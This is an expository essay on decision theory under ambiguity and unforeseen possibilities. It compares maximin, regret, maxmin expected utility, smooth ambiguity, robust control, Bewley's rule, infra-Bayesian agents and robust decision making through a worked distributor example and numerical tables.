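|---|---|---|---|
| A: open several shops | 120 | 40 | −60 |
| B: open one shop | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| C: leave the money in the bank | 30 | 30 | 30 |

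The figures are profits in thousands of dollars. As before, they also measure utility, so they already reflect how much the distributor would mind a loss. Old records show that the market is good in half of all years, but they do not reliably separate flat years from bad ones. The probability of a bad market, *q*, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, and the probability of a flat one is 0.5 − *q*. The expected utilities are:

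- A: 80 − 100*q*
- B: 60 − 40*q*
- C: 30

A is best when *q* is below 1/3, and B is best when it is above. The range includes 1/3, so checking both ends does not settle the choice. A Bayesian whose best estimate of *q* is 0.2 chooses A, which then has an expected utility of 60 against 52 for B. Someone who thinks no single value of *q* has good support needs another rule.

The next table applies the main candidates. In the formulas, *f* is a plan, *P* is a probability distribution and EU(*f*, *P*) is the expected utility of *f* under *P*. Unless otherwise noted, *P* ranges over the credal set, which here has one distribution for each value of *q* from 0.1 to 0.4.

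| Rule | Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, *q* = 0.2 | EU(*f*, *P*) | 60 | 52 | 30 | A |
| Maximin | lowest payoff | −60 | 10 | 30 | C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | α × highest payoff + (1 − α) × lowest payoff | 30 | 40 | 30 | B |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | largest shortfall from the best payoff in the same state | 90 | 50 | 90 | B |
| Maxmin expected utility | lowest EU(*f*, *P*) | 40 | 44 | 30 | B |
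| Minimax expected regret (lower is better) | largest shortfall from the best expected utility under the same *P* | 4 | 14 | 40 | A |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ = ln | average of φ(EU(*f*, *P*)), as an equivalent sure payoff | 52.9 | 49.6 | 30 | A |
| Robust control, θ = 100 | lowest EU(*f*, *P*) + θ*D*(*P*, *P*₀), over all *P* | 33.4 | 49.2 | 30 | B |
| Bewley | *f* beats *g* only if EU(*f*, *P*) > EU(*g*, *P*) for every *P* | 40 to 70 | 44 to 56 | 30 | A or B, whichever is the status quo |

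### Rules that use no probabilities

Maximin judges each plan by its worst payoff. The mathematician John Milnor gave axioms for it in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection, that the choice depends only on the worst state, however low the payoffs there are. If an earthquake would cost the distributor 1,000 under every plan, the worst payoff is −1,000 for all three, and maximin ranks them equally. Puppe and Schlag showed that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a person can ignore those states without breaking the axioms.

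The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he had in mind cases where the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities. His rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs, with weight α on the best. The distributor should choose C if α is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and about 0.58, and A if it is higher. Payoffs in a flat market do not affect these scores, so B would score 40 even if it earned only 11 in a flat market.

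Savage proposed minimax regret in the same year. Regret is the difference between what a plan earns and what the best plan would have earned in the same state. A's regret is largest in a bad market, where C would have earned 90 more, and C's is largest in a good market, where A would have earned 90 more. B's regret is never more than 50, so the rule favors B over both. The rule suits someone who will have to justify the decision afterwards to people who know how the market turned out.

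All three rules ignore useful evidence. The distributor knows that the market is good in half of all years, which is enough to give both A and B a higher expected utility than C for every permitted *q*, but maximin still chooses C.

### Rules that use a credal set

Maxmin expected utility keeps that evidence. It chooses the plan whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. A bad market hurts both plans, so both do worst at *q* = 0.4. It hurts A more, and B's expected utility there is 44 to A's 40.

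Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Two of them replace the part of the standard theory that Ellsberg's choices break:

- Certainty-independence means that mixing two acts with the same sure payoff never changes which of them is better. The standard axiom requires this for mixtures with any third act.
- Uncertainty aversion means that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

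Someone might accept the second axiom because splitting a stake between two bets can remove the uncertainty about expected value. For example, one bet might pay 100 in a flat market and another 100 in a bad one. The expected value of each could be anywhere from 10 to 40, but splitting the stake equally between them gives exactly 25, because the two probabilities always add up to 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies their axioms if and only if the person acts as if applying maxmin to some set of distributions.

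That set comes from the person's choices rather than directly from the evidence, so a large set could mean that the person knows little, or that they know a fair amount and are very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate what the person knows from how cautious they are. Their decision-maker assigns a probability μ to each distribution, works out the act's expected utility under each, transforms these expected utilities with an increasing function φ, and averages the results using μ. The spread of μ represents ambiguity, and the curvature of φ represents the person's attitude to it.

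In the table, φ is the natural logarithm and μ gives equal probability to *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4. A's expected utilities are 70 and 40, and the average of their logarithms equals the logarithm of 52.9. B's are 56 and 44, which gives 49.6, so the rule chooses A. A more cautious φ can reverse the choice. With φ(*x*) = −1/*x*³, the figures are 47.6 for A and 48.6 for B. As φ becomes more curved, the rule approaches maxmin.

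This decision-maker has a probability for everything and differs from a Bayesian only in applying φ. Averaging with μ alone gives *q* = 0.25 and expected utilities of 55 for A and 50 for B. A critic of the Bayesian view may instead ask what justifies μ. Treating all the distributions as equally likely relies on the principle of indifference, to which *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) also objects. The model is easier to justify when data could eventually reveal the right distribution. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived smooth preferences from axioms and studied a decision-maker who believes that data could do this.

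Regret can also be used with the credal set, but theorists define it in several ways, which *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) compares. One definition measures how far each option in the table falls short of the best choice for someone who knows *q* but not what the market will do. A falls short by at most 4, at *q* = 0.4, and B by up to 14, at *q* = 0.1, so the distributor chooses A. Another definition compares each option with the best choice for someone who also knows what the market will do, and averages the regrets across the states, weighted by *q*. The largest averages are then 37 for A, 33 for B and 53 for C, so the choice changes to B.

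### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed robust control from engineering, where it helps designers build machines that work even if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. The distributor starts with a single baseline distribution *P*₀, in which *q* is 0.2, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution *P*. The opponent wants to lower the distributor's expected utility but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P*, *P*₀), which measures how quickly data would reveal the change. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) gives a general formula of this type, in which nature chooses the worst distribution subject to a penalty. The formula covers both maxmin and expected utility.

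The result depends on θ:

| θ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.7 | 30 | A |
| 100 | 33.4 | 49.2 | 30 | B |
| 10 | −43.9 | 25.8 | 30 | C |

When θ is very large, the opponent hardly changes the probabilities and the rule agrees with expected utility, while a very small θ makes it agree with maximin. When θ is 100, the opponent facing plan A raises the probability of a bad market from 0.2 to 0.51 and lowers that of a good one from 0.5 to 0.21. This form of robust control therefore also protects the distributor against an error in the 0.5 probability of a good market, which is fixed in the credal set.

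Because a value of θ means little on its own, Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing one that makes the opponent's distribution hard to distinguish from the baseline using the available data. Later models allow for several baselines. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) separates uncertainty about which model is right from the fear that all of them are wrong.

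### Leaving some plans unranked

All the rules so far can compare any two plans. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002; first circulated in 1986) drops this requirement. Under its rule, a person prefers one plan to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. The distributor prefers both A and B to C, but has no preference between A and B, because A is better for some values of *q* and B for others.

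Bewley adds an assumption called inertia, under which people keep their current plan unless they prefer an alternative. A distributor already carrying out B would switch to A only for a bonus of more than 4, which is enough to make A better even at *q* = 0.4. A distributor already carrying out A would need a bonus of more than 14 to switch to B. Two businesses with the same evidence and goals could therefore keep different plans indefinitely.

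Bewley's rule explains why people often disagree about probabilities but rarely bet on them. Two Bayesians who disagree about a probability should be willing to bet on it. Under Bewley's rule, two people bet only if the lowest probability that one allows is higher than the highest that the other allows. The rule is less helpful as advice, because it does not say what a distributor with no existing plan should do. Bewley grants that a theory ought to explain as much as it can. He also accepts that rationality does not require inertia, and argues only that the two are compatible.

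*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines Bewley's rule with maxmin, using the same credal set for both. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. The distributor could use the first standard to convince a business partner that opening a shop is better than leaving the money in the bank. Only the second standard ranks B above A, and a less cautious partner need not accept that ranking.

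### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that credal sets cannot guide action at all, while admitting that they are tempting. Suppose a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. For the probability that the next object is toothpaste, a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems a more honest answer than 54 per cent.

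Now suppose that someone gives the chance of rain tomorrow the same range, and a bookmaker offers them two bets, one straight after the other:

- The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 in any weather. The person knows from the start that both offers are coming, cares only about money and will not change their mind about the rain between the two offers. The dry bet is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent, and the rain bet is favourable if it is above 40 per cent. The range allows either answer for each bet, so a permissive rule lets the person turn down both. Elga thinks turning down both cannot be rational, because taking both is certain to be better. Someone with a single probability for rain would always take at least one.

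Elga considers several ways for a defender of credal sets to avoid this result:

- The person could bet as if the probability were at the middle of the range, 45 per cent. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to them, and they might as well have had a single probability.
- Turning down the dry bet could narrow the person's range to between 60 and 80 per cent. But then people could become confident of rain just by deciding to wear a raincoat.
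- Turning down the dry bet could commit the person to taking the rain bet. But the rain bet has exactly the same possible results for someone who was never offered the dry bet. A person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maxmin expected utility escapes the argument. A maxmin bettor who already holds the dry bet will take the rain bet, because doing so replaces a possible loss with a sure $5. A bettor who has turned down the dry bet will also turn down the rain bet and end up with nothing, so a bettor who foresees both outcomes will take the dry bet.

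Bewley's rule also works here if the person plans ahead. It requires people to choose a plan that no other plan beats under every distribution, which rules out "take neither" because "take both" beats it. Elga objects to this kind of commitment. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion.

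At least one established rule passes the test, so the argument does not show that a rational person must have a single probability. But people who follow maxmin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, another weakness that Elga mentions.

### Changing plans after news

The distributor's credal set can produce this result with two new plans.

| Plan | Good | Flat | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
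| D | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| E | 0 | 60 | 60 |

E has an expected utility of 30 whatever *q* is, because a flat or bad market has a probability of exactly 0.5. D has an expected utility of 20 + 60*q*, which is between 26 and 44. A maxmin distributor therefore prefers E.

Now suppose the distributor will learn whether the market is going to be bad before choosing a plan. If the market is going to be bad, both plans pay 60. Otherwise, the distributor updates each distribution with Bayes' rule, which puts the probability of a flat market between 1/6 and 4/9. The lowest expected utility is then 10 for E and 22.2 for D, so the distributor switches to D. E was attractive because the ambiguity of its payoff in a flat market and that of its payoff in a bad market offset each other, and they no longer do once a bad market is ruled out.

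Al-Najjar and Weinstein built several problems of this kind from a version of Ellsberg's urn. They argue that anyone who endorses the usual Ellsberg choices must also accept at least one of three embarrassments. With the distributor's plans, these are:

- **Choosing something worse in every state.** Suppose the distributor can commit to D now for nothing, or pay 1 to choose between D and E after the news. A distributor who does not foresee the switch expects to choose E and so values waiting at 29, compared with 26 for committing to D. After the news it chooses D anyway, and has paid 1 for something it could have had for nothing.
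- **Refusing free information.** A distributor who does foresee the switch knows that the news will lead to D, worth 26, and that ignorance will lead to E, worth 30. It would pay up to 4 not to hear the news.
- **Taking account of sunk costs.** Suppose the 60 in a bad market comes from insurance that the distributor must buy in advance, and that a bad market otherwise pays nothing. Without insurance, the best plan is D, with a lowest expected utility of 20. With insurance at a price of *S*, it is E, with 30 − *S*. A distributor that always sticks to its original plan buys the insurance at a price of 9 and chooses E when it hears that the market will not be bad. At a price of 11, it does not buy and chooses D after the same news. Insurance no longer matters at that point, but the choice still depends on its price.

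Theorists have proposed two repairs. One, by Hanany and Klibanoff, lets people discard any distributions that would make them abandon their original plan. To stay with E, the distributor would have to discard every value of *q* above about 0.206. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing in the news justifies this, since people should change their beliefs to fit the facts rather than their plans.

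Epstein and Schneider instead restrict the combinations of credal set and news to those that cause no conflict. They require that combining one distribution's probability for the news with another's probabilities after the news always gives a distribution in the set. News about whether the market is good meets this condition because every distribution in the set gives a good market a probability of 0.5, but news about whether the market is bad does not meet it. The distributor could add the missing distributions, but the probability of a good market would then range from 0.33 to 0.75, and the distributor would lose the only figure that had reliable support.

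Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that people who allow for ambiguity have to give something up. They would like to have three things:

1. the freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity;
2. consequentialism, which means judging a choice only by what can still happen;
3. dynamic consistency, which means still wanting to carry out the original plan when the time comes.

No theory can have all of these in full. In Siniscalchi's view, the distributor refuses the news because hearing it would take away its ability to commit to E, not because it dislikes information. If it could sign a binding contract for E, it would have no reason to avoid the news. Siniscalchi also points out that the information in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example would be worthless even to someone who could commit. The same is true of the distributor's news, since D and E pay the same in a bad market.

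In the original choice between A, B and C, the distributor can plan to choose C if the news is that the market will be bad and A otherwise, and will still want to follow that plan after hearing the news. Using the news this way raises the lowest expected utility from 44 to 76.

Siniscalchi assumes that people have already thought about their preferences and decided to keep them, so they have no reason to be embarrassed by them. This reply does not apply to someone still deciding whether to adopt maxmin, for whom the loss of 4 is a reason against it. But the loss arises only where news separates payoffs that had offset each other, and a binding contract can remove it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exempt Bewley's rule and minimax regret from their criticism.

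### Regret and the available options

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone offers the distributor plan F, which earns 170 in a good market and loses 100 in a flat or bad one. Its expected utility is 35 for every *q*, always less than that of A or B. But F raises the best payoff in a good market from 120 to 170. B's largest regret rises from 50 to 100 while A's stays at 90, so minimax regret now selects A.

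When regret is measured against the best expected utility, adding F does not change the choice, because F is never the best plan under any distribution in the credal set. But adding a plan that earned 40, 0 and 100 in the three markets would change the choice from A to B. That plan would be the best at *q* = 0.4, with an expected utility of 60, so A's largest expected regret would be 20 and B's would be 16.

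Nehring defends this kind of dependence, arguing that a rational person facing ambiguity wants a choice that holds up well against the alternatives, so the choice should depend on what the alternatives are. Stoye goes further and treats such dependence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. The dependence is reasonable for a manager whose shareholders will compare the results with what rival plans would have earned. It is harder to defend for someone who only wants the money, since having F available does not change what A or B will earn.

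It also creates a difficulty when options disappear. If F is withdrawn before the distributor decides, the right choice is A if F still counts and B if it does not. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use regret about lost opportunities to explain some common patterns of behaviour, and work out when counting those opportunities guarantees a form of dynamic consistency.

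### Where the credal set comes from

The limits of a credal set can be as arbitrary as a single probability, though people often adopt the set to avoid that arbitrariness. Suppose the distributor decides that *q* could be at most 0.3 instead of 0.4. The lowest expected utilities become 50 for A and 48 for B, so the maxmin choice switches to A. The choice depends on whether the upper limit is above 1/3, just as a Bayesian's choice depends on whether the best estimate is. Elga's complaint about the middle of the range also applies here. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 per cent and follows maxmin will pay up to exactly $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

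Widening the set of distributions to be safe also has drawbacks. If the distributor stops trusting the 0.5 and allows every possible distribution, maxmin expected utility becomes maximin and selects C. Bewley's rule would then leave all three plans unranked.

Evidence may also fail to narrow the set. Suppose the distributor finds a newspaper that classified 20 past years as 10 good, 8 flat and 2 bad. If each distribution in the set treats the years as independent, with fixed probabilities, then updating it on its own changes nothing, because it makes the same prediction for next year as before. The value *q* = 0.4 remains in the set, although the newspaper's record is

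(0.1² × 0.4⁸) ÷ (0.4² × 0.1⁸) = 4,096

times as likely if *q* is 0.1. Maxmin continues to favour B.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, deal with this by weighting each distribution by how well it has predicted the data. If *q* = 0.1 has a weight of 1, *q* = 0.4 has a weight of 1/4,096, and regret under it hardly matters. The distributor can then learn from experience without choosing a prior over the distributions. With enough data, the result is close to what a Bayesian would reach from almost any prior.

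### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, applies the maxmin idea to artificial agents that learn from experience. An infra-Bayesian agent gives ordinary probabilities to some possibilities and uses a credal set for others. Unlike a simple maxmin agent, when it updates, it stores with each distribution a constant for the value of the outcomes that its observations have ruled out.

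In the choice between D and E, an agent that learns the market will not be bad still counts 60*q* for the bad market. D therefore still scores 20 + 60*q* and E scores 30, so the agent sticks with E. In Siniscalchi's terms, the agent preserves dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism, because the bad market still affects its choice even though it can no longer happen.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They tested it on small problems in which it repeatedly chooses between two arms, like those of slot machines. In one problem, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, chooses new probabilities at every step,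 so the agent can't learn them from past results. The agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. An agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always chooses arm 1. It loses at most 0.5 per step compared with the best choice, when the real probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent, which chooses arm 2, loses at most 0.3 per step, when the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The result is correct, but the comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian who considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose arm 2.

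In another experiment, one arm paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agents had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with a 1 per cent chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities to learn which arm was better, but had no probability for whether its world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here is the total expected loss compared with the best choices in that world.

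| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its caution greatly reduced its reward when nearly all the worlds were safe. The better arm yields about 70 in 100 pulls, and the agent lost nearly 40 of that by avoiding it. The Bayesian agent would have lost only about 6 or 7 on average, including losses in the occasional risky world.

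A Bayesian does not need an accurate prior to avoid the catastrophes. Compared with the other arm, each pull of the better arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that knows which arm is better should therefore avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian who put that probability at 10 per cent would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would lose about as much in the safe worlds. One who put it at 1 per cent would do well if most worlds were safe and very badly if they were not. The infra-Bayesian agent does not have to choose between these probabilities, but it accepts the losses from caution even when good evidence shows that risky worlds are rare.

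## Choosing when the list of states may be incomplete

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the arm with the rare catastrophic loss because its designers had listed that loss as a possibility. Worst-case rules protect only against listed states. Suppose a gambler who knows only European roulette bets $1 on each number from 0 to 36. The winning bet returns $36 of the $37, so the worst result on the gambler's list is a loss of $1. If the wheel is American, the ball may land on 00, and the gambler loses all $37.

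Maximin has the same weakness. It ranks leaving the distributor's savings in the bank first because the bank paid 30 in every listed market, but the table had no row for the bank failing. Adding a row for "anything else" doesn't fix this, because the plans would all tie, as they did in the earthquake example.

Worst-case rules can also guard against outcomes that cannot happen. Faulkner and colleagues include in their classification possibilities that people wrongly believe could happen. For example, a gambler who mistakes a European roulette wheel for an American one may pay for protection against 00, which European wheels don't have.

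People who suspect their list of states is incomplete can try to limit the damage from a surprise without knowing what it will be. They can do this in several ways, each relying on an assumption that is easy to overlook.

### Capping the loss

Take the distributor's plans to open several shops (A) or one shop (B). If the chance of a bad market is 0.2, A is worth 60 and B is worth 52. Now suppose that something unlisted could ruin either plan. Under A, the distributor would lose the 200 it had invested and borrowed. Under B, a partner has agreed by contract to bear any loss above 50. If *p* is the probability of such an event, the expected utilities are:

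- A: 60(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 60 − 260*p*
- B: 52(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 52 − 102*p*

These are equal when 158*p* = 8, so B is better if *p* is above about 5 per cent. In general, if one plan is better by *d* on the listed states but would lose *L* more in a surprise, the break-even probability is

*d* ÷ (*d* + *L*).

The distributor only has to judge whether *p* could be above 5 per cent, not estimate it. If *p* could not be above 5 per cent, A is better. If it could be either above or below, a cautious distributor will choose B. This judgement is easier than listing the events, because *p* covers every unlisted event that would ruin the plan and can exceed 5 per cent even if each one is unlikely. The distributor can also work out the possible loss without knowing the cause, by adding up what it has at stake.

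A record without ruin is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If *p*, the probability of ruin in each venture, were 5 per cent, the chance of 20 similar ventures in a row escaping ruin would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after 59 ventures.

The test depends heavily on the cap.

| What happens in the surprise | Loss under A | Loss under B | B is better if *p* is above |
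|---|---|---|---|
| The partner pays in full | 200 | 50 | 5.1% |
| The partner pays half of what it owes | 200 | 125 | 9.6% |
| The partner pays nothing | 200 | 200 | Never |
| A's debts turn out to be unlimited, and the partner pays in full | 2,000 | 50 | 0.4% |

A cap can fail in the same event that makes it necessary. In 2008 the insurer AIG, which had sold banks protection against mortgage losses, needed a government rescue to meet its obligations. Lehman and colleagues trace the mortgage crisis partly to a model that assumed high-risk borrowers would not default in large numbers at once. Lenders trusted the model and took on more of the risk it left out. The distributor should therefore check whether an event that ruined its shop would also ruin its partner.

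### Reserves and reversible steps

A reserve helps the distributor respond to a surprise. Cash is especially useful because the distributor can decide what to buy after learning what has happened. If holding the reserve costs 3 a year in lost income, and having none in a crisis would mean losing 100 in a forced sale, the reserve is worthwhile when the chance of a crisis is above 3 per cent a year.

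Spare equipment is less flexible, and the same event may disable both the original and the spare. If two vans each break down independently on 5 per cent of days, both are out of action on 0.25 per cent of days. If bad fuel also stops both vans on 1 per cent of days, both are out of action on about 1.25 per cent of days, five times as often. Likewise, the fire at Browns Ferry disabled all five cooling systems.

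The distributor can also start small. Suppose the chance of an unlisted disaster under plan A is 10 per cent. Opening all the shops at once is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 200, or 34. A trial with one temporary shop costs 5 and lets the distributor cancel the rest if a problem appears. If the trial exposes half of such problems, the chance of a disaster after expansion falls to 5 per cent, and the whole plan is worth 54 − 10 − 5, or 39. Option value is the economists' term for the gain from being able to decide later, with more information.

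If the trial would expose only a tenth of such problems, the plan is worth 31 and the distributor would do better without it. The plan breaks even if the trial would expose a quarter of them. Running a trial therefore assumes that large-scale problems also show up on a small scale, and soon enough to matter.

Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale first. Steele and Stefánsson's short book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) describes a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her decision table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't. It omits the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Because moths breed, even a small release may be impossible to reverse. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it destroyed the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests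 with imported species ended badly.

Waiting is not always reversible either, as Britain's delay over Covid-19 showed.

### Plans that are good enough in many futures

A water company cannot run a small trial of a thirty-year plan, but it can test the plan in a computer model. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making:

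1. Start with a proposed plan.
2. Run it through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Find the combinations in which the plan fails to meet its goals, and look for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Robust satisficing means choosing a plan that does well enough in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

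In a 2010 study, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. They found that the agency's plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain seeped into the groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. Expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, and adding other measures if shortages looked likely, eliminated more than 80 per cent of them.

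These reductions are in simulated failures, so they show that the agency used the method to find weaknesses it could fix, but not that it avoided 80 per cent of its real dangers. More runs will not reveal a danger that no variable in the model represents.

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a related method called info-gap decision theory. The user chooses a minimum acceptable result, starts from a best estimate, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a plan falls below the minimum. The plan that tolerates the largest error wins. For the distributor, the best estimate of *q*, the chance of a bad market, is 0.2:

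| Minimum expected utility | A is acceptable up to | B is acceptable up to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | *q* = 0.35 | *q* = 0.375 | B |
| 50 | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.25 | A |

The choice depends on how much the distributor needs to earn, which is often easier to state than a probability. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap is a worst-case rule applied around an estimate that may be badly wrong. If the true value of *q* is 0.8, it matters little which plan tolerates an error of 0.15. The method also varies only quantities the user has already listed, so, like maximin, it doesn't account for an unlisted flood that closes the road.

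### Dividing money equally

Simple rules may do better than complicated ones because they rely on fewer estimates. The best-known evidence is *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), in which Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio with dividing the money equally among the available assets. They tested each method on seven data sets, using returns that had not gone into its estimates. No method consistently beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that extra return.

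Optimisation is better in theory, but it needs an estimate of each asset's average return. If a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 5 ÷ √120, or about 0.46 points. That is roughly as large as the monthly return investors hope to earn above the safe rate. An optimiser therefore tends to put too much money into shares that have merely been lucky. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 assets.

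Later studies narrowed this conclusion. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that optimised portfolios had done poorly because returns were estimated over short recent periods. When they used longer records, or even crude but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found in 2011 that combining an optimised portfolio with equal shares did better than equal shares alone in most of their tests. The evidence supports distrusting noisy estimates, but it does not show that equal shares are best.

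This evidence also concerns ambiguity more than unawareness, since the investor knows which assets are available and is unsure only about their returns. Equal shares protect against an unforeseen disaster at a single company, but not against one that affects everything on the list. Someone who divided their money equally among Russian companies in 1913 would have lost all of it after the revolution.

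### Many attempts and a filter

Lehman and colleagues recommend diversifying ways of acting as well as assets. They contrast two strategies. In "anticipate-and-train", which describes most machine learning, designers collect the problems they can foresee and train one system to solve them. In "diversify-and-filter", many different solutions operate at once, events eliminate some, and the survivors produce new variants.

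Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution copes with the unforeseen through four mechanisms:

- Only lineages that persist over long periods remain, which removes fragile ones.
- Life keeps producing different ways of surviving, each of which amounts to a bet on the future.
- When one species adapts, it creates new situations that test others.
- Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

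Their example of the result is the zebra mussel, which reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread rapidly through waters where it had not evolved. But successful invaders are the ones people notice, and many species that arrive in a new place die out.

Variety works partly because it raises the chance that at least one variant survives. If each of ten variants has a 30 per cent chance of surviving some surprise, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent. On average, though, seven of the ten still fail. The strategy suits an investor who owns a small part of many businesses, or a government that funds many research projects. It does little for a distributor who owns one business, and nobody can use it to choose a policy for the whole planet, because there is only one.

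The filter also depends on future shocks resembling past ones. Lehman and colleagues say the strategy relies on the Lindy effect, the idea that what has lasted a long time will probably outlast something untested. The coelacanth, a fish that has existed for some 400 million years, is an example. But the large dinosaurs had also lasted for more than 100 million years when an asteroid wiped them out. Lehman and colleagues argue from biology and do not test the strategy in a learning system, though they see no reason engineers could not build it into one.

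### Putting a value on the unknown

Steele and Stefánsson show that caution about unlisted events is consistent with expected utility, although these policies can look like alternatives to it. They add a column headed "??" to the decision table. The column stands for a broad class of possibilities that the agent cannot yet describe but thinks it might come to understand. It is a limited catch-all, since it is not meant to cover everything the agent has missed.

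They apply the idea to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change. Suppose a policymaker thinks that, in every listed event, using it would be 20 units better than not using it, and she gives "??" a probability of 0.1. She should still reject it if she expects it to be more than 180 units worse in the "??" column, because 0.9 × 20 = 0.1 × 180. She would then be maximising expected utility, even though she would seem to be rejecting an option that is better whatever happens if we considered only the listed events.

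If the decision maker rejects geoengineering despite preferring it in every listed event, an observer can infer that she thinks the unlisted events count heavily against it. The observer can't tell from that choice alone whether she thinks those events are fairly likely and bad, or unlikely and catastrophic. A probability of 0.01 and a difference of 1,980 units would give the same result.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish an incomplete list from a list that describes an event too vaguely. For example, a policymaker may list "geoengineering causes severe smog" and suspect that the smog would have other effects she can't name. She can split the event into "severe smog but nothing else unusual" and "severe smog and something else", then consider what she would choose in each case. This doesn't work if she suspects that every event on her list divides in some way she has never thought of, because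 then she has no fully described case to compare with the others.

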